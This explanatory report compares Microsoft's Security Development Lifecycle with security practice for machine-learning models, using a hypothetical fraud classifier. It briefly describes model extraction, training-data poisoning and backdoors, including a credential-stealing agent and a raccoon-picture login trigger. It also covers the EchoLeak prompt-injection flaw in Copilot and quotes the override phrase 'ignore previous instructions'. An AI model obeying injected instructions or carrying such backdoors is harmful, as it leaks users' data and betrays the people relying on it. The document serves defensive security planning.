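Software companies were deciding how much security testing to pay for well before most of them used machine learning. Many now follow a *security development lifecycle* (SDL), which includes security steps at every stage of making software, from design to responding to security problems after release. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues compared the protection of machine-learning models with Microsoft's SDL and listed what was still missing.

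### How Microsoft built security into development

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. Kumar and colleagues trace it to an error in a single line of code that ran by default. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved memory for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, sometimes with the attacker's own instructions. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, emailed all employees that security had to improve. The company then stopped developing new software for two months to look for flaws in its existing software.

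Lipner and Howard (2005) of Microsoft explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that this search did in weeks the work that belonged in several stages of development. In 2004 Microsoft made a permanent process mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network. Stand-alone games for very young children were exempt. The last column of the table gives a counterpart for the company that sells fraud scores.

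| Stage | What a software team does under the SDL | Counterpart for the fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers take a security class every year | Data scientists learn how extraction, poisoning and evasion work |
| Requirements | The team gets an adviser from a central security group and agrees which flaws would block release | The company sets the lowest acceptable cost of copying the model |
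| Design | The team lists everything outsiders can reach and writes a threat model | The company decides whether shops see scores or only verdicts |
| Implementation | Developers follow coding rules, scan and review the code, and feed it malformed inputs (*fuzzing*) | Data scientists check where payment records came from and look for poison |
| Verification | The team reviews and tests the nearly finished product, including old code | Testers attack the trained classifier |
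| Release | The central group carries out a final security review | Someone outside the product team compares the results with the limit |
| Response | The company fixes reported flaws and looks for their causes | The company watches queries and retrains the model when needed |

The agreement on which flaws block release is called a *bug bar*. A team might decide, for example, to release nothing with a known flaw rated "critical" or "important". *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) says that nobody should relax the bar once the team has set it, and that the security adviser must be free to report a failure without interference from the project team. The final review takes place two to six months before the software is complete, early enough for the team to act on a bad result. Reviewers also re-examine bugs previously dismissed as harmless.

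Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's security group ranked threat modelling first among the steps of its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and considered code review, automated tools and fuzzing much more thorough than penetration tests of a finished product. If a late test found many flaws, the group took this as a sign that earlier steps had failed, and sent the team back to them. Lipner and Howard admit that the ranking rests on the group's opinions. But if it is right, a company that red-teams a finished model and does nothing earlier is relying on one of the SDL's weaker steps. Most of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China described testing that began only after the software was built.

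### Whether the SDL reduced vulnerabilities

Kumar and colleagues report that the number of known vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005, two versions of Microsoft's database software. The Windows figure matches Microsoft security strategist Jeff Jones's comparison of each version's first year on sale. Microsoft fixed 65 flaws in XP and 36 in Vista in those years, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems*.

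Computerworld's *Microsoft* also counts flaws still open at the end of the year, and gives totals of 129 for XP and 66 for Vista, a fall of 49%. The two articles disagree slightly about XP. If 54 of its 129 flaws were still open, as Computerworld reports, Microsoft had fixed 75, not the 65 in the other article. If the total was 119, the articles match and the fall in the total is also 45%.

Critics gave several reasons to distrust the counts. Hermansen (2007) objected in *6 Month Vista Vuln Report, Debunked* that an earlier report by Jones left out flaws that Microsoft had fixed without announcing them. Michael Cherry, an analyst quoted in eWeek's *MS Vista more secure than Linux Mac OS X*, worried that an obsession with counts would pressure companies to manipulate them. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner noted that businesses were slow to switch to Vista. Attackers and researchers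 may therefore have had less reason to look for flaws in it, which would lower the number reported.

Other biases make flaw counts understate Vista's improvement. Howard (2008) points out in *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* that Vista contained more code than the last major update of XP and was still on track for about half as many flaws. More people were probably hunting for flaws in 2007 than in 2002. A count also misses any reduction in the harm each flaw can do. Vista made it easier to use a computer without administrator rights, and 12 of its first 23 security bulletins described a smaller impact on people who did so.

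The SQL Server figure depends on when the counting stops. According to SQLServerCentral's *The first one*, nobody had published a flaw in SQL Server 2005 for nearly three years after its release in November 2005, so a count that ended then would have shown a fall of 100%. Then several flaws appeared at once. Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* on what seem to be the same flaws lists four, spread over three generations of the product. The numbers are so small that one more reported flaw can change the fall from 91% (11 flaws to one) to 82% (11 to two).

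Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the SDL had improved security, although their paper ends by describing it as effective. In their most striking example, the successor to the web server that Code Red had infected needed only one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default. No before-and-after comparison can separate the SDL's effect from everything else that changed, because nobody built the same product without it. But the counts fell for several products, and even Pescatore, who questioned the measurements, thought Vista was a major improvement. The SDL probably helped, but these counts cannot establish how much.

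### What software teams do today

The fair comparison for model testing is with what software teams do in practice, not with a security development lifecycle (SDL) that they follow only on paper. The best-known record of that practice is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), for which assessors interview companies about their security programmes. Its publisher, Black Duck, sells software-security products.

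Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) covers 130 firms. Of these, 90.0% linked software security with incident response, 87.7% used external penetration testers, and 86.2% used automated tools to review code. Threat modelling doesn't appear under that name among the ten most common activities, the tenth of which was done by 79.2% of firms. However, 83.1% did a related activity, reviewing the design of security features.

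These firms are far from typical. The BSIMM project began in 2008 with organisations known for good software security, and those that take part use the results to manage their own programmes, which were on average over five years old. The percentages count firms rather than products, so a firm that hires penetration testers only for its main product still counts fully. The BSIMM lists regular penetration testing of all applications and mandatory code review for every project as separate activities, and neither was among the ten most common.

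The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organisations. Black Duck's (2026) announcement gives changes rather than levels, so it cannot be used to update the percentages. It reports that AI is now the main reason security priorities are changing, but two of its three examples concern code written by AI. Twelve per cent more organisations ranked the risks of such code to decide where they could safely use it, and 10% more wrote special rules for checking it. Neither activity would show whether a rival could copy the fraud company's classifier. The third, a 10% rise in teams that gather intelligence on new AI vulnerabilities, is more relevant but does not involve a test.

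Software teams also neglect parts of the SDL. Only 51.2% of organisations in the previous edition of the BSIMM gave their teams basic security training, the lowest share it had recorded, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck's BSIMM15 Shows How Companies Tackle AI and Supply Chain Risks*. Black Duck says such training has since begun to recover. Veracode, which also sells security tools, reports in its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) that known flaws are accumulating faster than teams can fix them.

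The rates are much lower among ordinary businesses. Only 25% of UK businesses have a formal plan for responding to incidents, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, and 11% told DSIT in 2023 that they had carried out penetration testing. Compared with that 11%, it seems less unusual that at most a few per cent attack a model before release, especially as most UK businesses have no model of their own.

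The gap is clearer among large companies. Nearly nine in ten BSIMM firms used outsiders to attack their software, while probably no more than 46% of the security leaders HackerOne surveyed already used outside testers for AI. The two groups differ, and HackerOne's respondents were often testing products they had bought. Even so, some companies that accept the case for outside testing of software have evidently not extended it to AI.

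### Gaps in development

Kumar and colleagues went through the stages of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) and identified what software teams had that model developers lacked. Some of those gaps have since closed.

Security analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public database from the US nonprofit MITRE that describes each attack technique, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. MITRE now maintains a similar catalogue, ATLAS, of real tactics and techniques against AI systems (SecureFlag, *Secure SDLC*, 2026). ATLAS has entries for poisoning training data and for extracting a model through its interface, so a team writing a threat model no longer has to start from academic papers. The team can't use it to estimate how likely either attack is, because companies have reported so few cases.

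Secure coding guidance has improved less. Programmers have detailed rules for languages such as Python and C, and Kumar and colleagues wanted equivalents for machine learning, graded by how much harm a mistake could do. For example, an outdated random-number function is acceptable for numbering an operating system's processes but not for protecting secrets. OWASP and the US standards institute NIST have since published guidance on building AI systems. In February, Microsoft (2026) extended its SDL to AI in *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*. The extension covers six areas, including threat modelling, the release of models and ways to shut a system down, but Microsoft said practical instructions would follow in "the coming months". Some of the difficulty is inherent. A reviewer can check line by line that a program never writes past the end of a buffer, but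 a developer told to use trustworthy data must still work out how to tell whether data is trustworthy.

Software teams also analyse programs automatically, either by running them to find faults (*dynamic analysis*) or by examining them without running them (*static analysis*). Dynamic tools for models existed in 2020, and Kumar and colleagues wanted them to cover model extraction as well. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now includes extraction attacks. Static analysis of models remains weak. Scanners can find ordinary malware in a model file, but Microsoft's scanner for backdoors has to run the model. Khilar's method of reading a trigger from the weights comes closest to static analysis, but it has so far been limited to small models.

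Developers can also sign a model, a step that Kumar and colleagues did not list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models in 2025. A valid signature proves who published the file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a hash, it does not show whether the model has been poisoned.

Logging was another gap. An operating system records events such as the start of a new program and forwards them to a central monitoring system, where analysts look for unusual activity. Kumar and colleagues proposed that developers run the attacks they fear most and check that each leaves a recognisable trace in the logs. The fraud company could do this with almost no extra work during its extraction test by asking colleagues who know nothing about the test to find the simulated rival among the other accounts.

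The last gap at this stage was in detection and monitoring. Analysts share detection rules for ordinary attacks in a common format called Sigma, so that one company's discovery protects others. Anthropic shares signs of distillation with other developers and cloud providers, which does something similar for a small group. A company outside that group has to write most of its own rules for recognising extraction.

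### Gaps at release and after an attack

Software teams run many security checks automatically whenever a developer changes the code. Model developers can now do the same with prompt-injection and jailbreak scanners such as garak. Extraction and poisoning tests are harder to run this often because the tester has to train new models. For the fraud classifier, that might take an hour. For a large language model, retraining from scratch to measure the effect of poisoned documents would cost as much as training the original did, so a developer has to experiment on smaller models and hope that the results also hold for the large one.

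Red teaming has changed the most. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues could name only Facebook as having an AI red team, whereas outside groups now test the leading developers' models before release. In their scheme, threat modelling estimates how much damage an attack would do, and red teaming helps to estimate how likely it is. A red team measures how hard an attack is for someone who tries, but the likelihood of an attack also depends on what attackers want and what else they could do with their time.

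Kumar and colleagues also proposed *transparency centres* for models. Microsoft, Kaspersky and Huawei run such centres for software, where visitors can inspect their source code in secure rooms. OpenAI has admitted researchers to its offices in a broadly similar role, though their visits are longer and more restricted. Reading a model's billions of weights, unlike reading source code, usually doesn't show a visitor what the system will do. Visitors to a model developer would learn more from examining the training data and test records and running their own attacks.

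A flaw found in ordinary software receives a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and a severity score out of 10. Kumar and colleagues cite a flaw in Internet Explorer, CVE-2020-0674, which scored 7.5. The system now covers some flaws in AI products. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that allowed an incoming email to make the assistant leak a user's data. The flaw received a CVE number, and Microsoft scored it 9.3.

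A weakness in the model itself is harder to list and score. If a rival can copy a classifier with 100,000 queries, the harm depends on what the classifier cost to build and who the owner's competitors are, so two companies with identical models could need different scores. Analysts also compare version numbers against the CVE list to check whether their organisation is affected, but a classifier that one company trained on its own payments has no other users to warn. A CVE number makes more sense for a widely used open model, since thousands of products may contain the same backdoor.

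A plan for responding to an attack has to cover how far the damage extends and how to contain it. With ransomware, responders look for machines connected to the infected one and take them off the network. With a poisoned model, they would have to find every system that uses its outputs and every model fine-tuned from it. Kumar and colleagues left open which evidence investigators should keep, but suggested the model file, queries, training data and logs as candidates. A company can decide this before release. If the fraud company deletes its query logs after a week, it can't investigate an extraction that took three months, and if it keeps only the latest version of its training data, it can't tell when the poisoned records arrived.

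Finally, the two fields differ in how they repair flaws. Microsoft releases software patches on a set day each month, and customers install them. When users corrupted its chatbot Tay, the company switched it off. A bank cannot switch off its fraud detector without a replacement, and a company whose model runs on customers' own devices may be unable to reach every copy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

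Models are hard to repair largely because of how they work, and better tools may not change that. A software fix usually alters a few lines, while retraining can change every weight. Suppose the fraud company removes some poisoned records and retrains, and the new classifier gives the same result as the old one for 99.9% of payments. At ten million payments a year, 10,000 would be classified differently, some of them wrongly. The company would have to repeat its accuracy tests and its attacks, whereas a software team could concentrate on the parts of the program that the fix changed.

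Retraining may not remove the weakness. Kumar and colleagues saw no clear way to confirm that a repaired model was free of the old vulnerability, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Fok and colleagues found this with their altered card payments. No repair can undo an extraction, because the attacker already has a copy of the model.

Models also have no exact specification. A program that writes outside its reserved memory is always wrong, so testers can recognise the fault, but no rule states which payments are fraudulent. When the classifier accepts a fraudulent payment, the company cannot tell from that one case whether the cause was an attack, a poisoned record or an ordinary error. Language models also receive instructions and data as one stream of text, which lets a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" work as an attack. Programmers prevent many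 attacks on databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as an instruction. Microsoft gives the mixing of instructions and data in language models as one reason why older threat models miss AI-specific attacks.

Models also fail at some rate, whereas a software bug usually appears every time the same conditions recur. A literal bug bar of "no known critical flaws" would block nearly every model, since a determined tester can almost always find an adversarial example. Developers therefore have to set the bar as a success rate or a cost, such as the €25,000 limit in the extraction test. The difference is one of degree, since Lipner and Howard acknowledge that fuzzing runs for a limited time and can miss bugs, and they doubt that anyone will ever release software without vulnerabilities. But each bug a software team fixes reduces the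 number left. A model's weaknesses are not separate items, so a developer could not easily produce even the rough before-and-after counts that Microsoft had for Windows.

The SDL also relies on reviewers being able to find dangerous behaviour in code, but much of a model's behaviour comes from data. Microsoft imagines a face-recognition login that accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle because an attacker has poisoned its training data. Anyone with the picture can then log in, although the program's code has not changed. Microsoft concludes that training data and weights need as much protection as source code. That is sensible, but it does not replace review. A reviewer might spot the raccoon but would have little chance of spotting the fraudster's genuine 58-euro purchase.

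### What ordinary controls still stop

These differences make a model's weaknesses harder to find and fix, but a company can often stop an attack without finding or fixing them. Raff and colleagues made this argument about robust training. It also applies to much of the SDL, whose oldest principles include switching off features that few customers need and giving each program only the access it requires.

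The theft of a layer from OpenAI's models depended on combining two features of the interface, so OpenAI could block the attack without changing the models. A designer who had asked which customers needed both features at once might have prevented the theft.

The second principle can limit the harm from a backdoor that nobody has detected. If a company ran Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing agent but let it contact only a short list of approved addresses, the theft would fail, and the company might discover the backdoor from the log of blocked connections. This works only when the harmful behaviour needs access that the agent's job doesn't require, so an agent whose job is to write code could still write insecure code.

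Provenance records, hashes, identity checks and restricted access to the weights file each block or slow some attacks. Other attacks look like normal use, such as those by a patient rival with a genuine account or a fraudster who makes real purchases. A company with limited time should put the ordinary controls in place first, then aim its adversarial testing at the attacks that look like normal use.

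### What the law requires and what standards advise

The main binding rule in Europe is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of some regulated products. Suppliers must ensure that these systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". Model extraction fits that last term, although the article does not mention it by name.

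Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test. Article 9 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and probability thresholds that the suppliers have set in advance. This resembles a bug bar adapted to systems that fail statistically. The duty is looser than a list of compulsory attacks, because a supplier could still argue that an extraction test was not appropriate for its product.

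The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The binding date depends on that amendment, so suppliers should check the consolidated text of the Act before planning around either date. The fraud company probably has no duty under Article 15, because the Act's entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

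The Act places separate duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers must test for systemic risks, such as help with weapons, so the article does not clearly require them to estimate how much a competitor would have to spend to copy their model.

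The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements, or show this by other means. Its security commitments for the most capable models concentrate more on unauthorised access to the weights and on theft, including by insiders, than on customers who copy a model through its ordinary interface.

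ETSI, a European standards body, addresses extraction more directly in EN 304 223, its baseline security standard for AI. The standard calls for security testing before release, and for controls on customer-facing interfaces, such as query rate limits, to make reverse engineering harder. It also covers protecting and documenting training data. Many of its provisions use the word "shall", but they bind only companies that choose to follow the standard or have promised to.

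In the United States, NIST's publications are also advisory. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks and defences but sets no requirements. SP 800-218A is closer to a security development lifecycle for models, since it adapts NIST's general guidance on secure software to generative AI. Its recommendations include checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.

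A contract can make any of this advice binding. The shops that buy fraud scores could require the seller to meet EN 304 223, run an extraction test before each major release and give them the test record. The seller would then owe its customers more than Article 15 requires.
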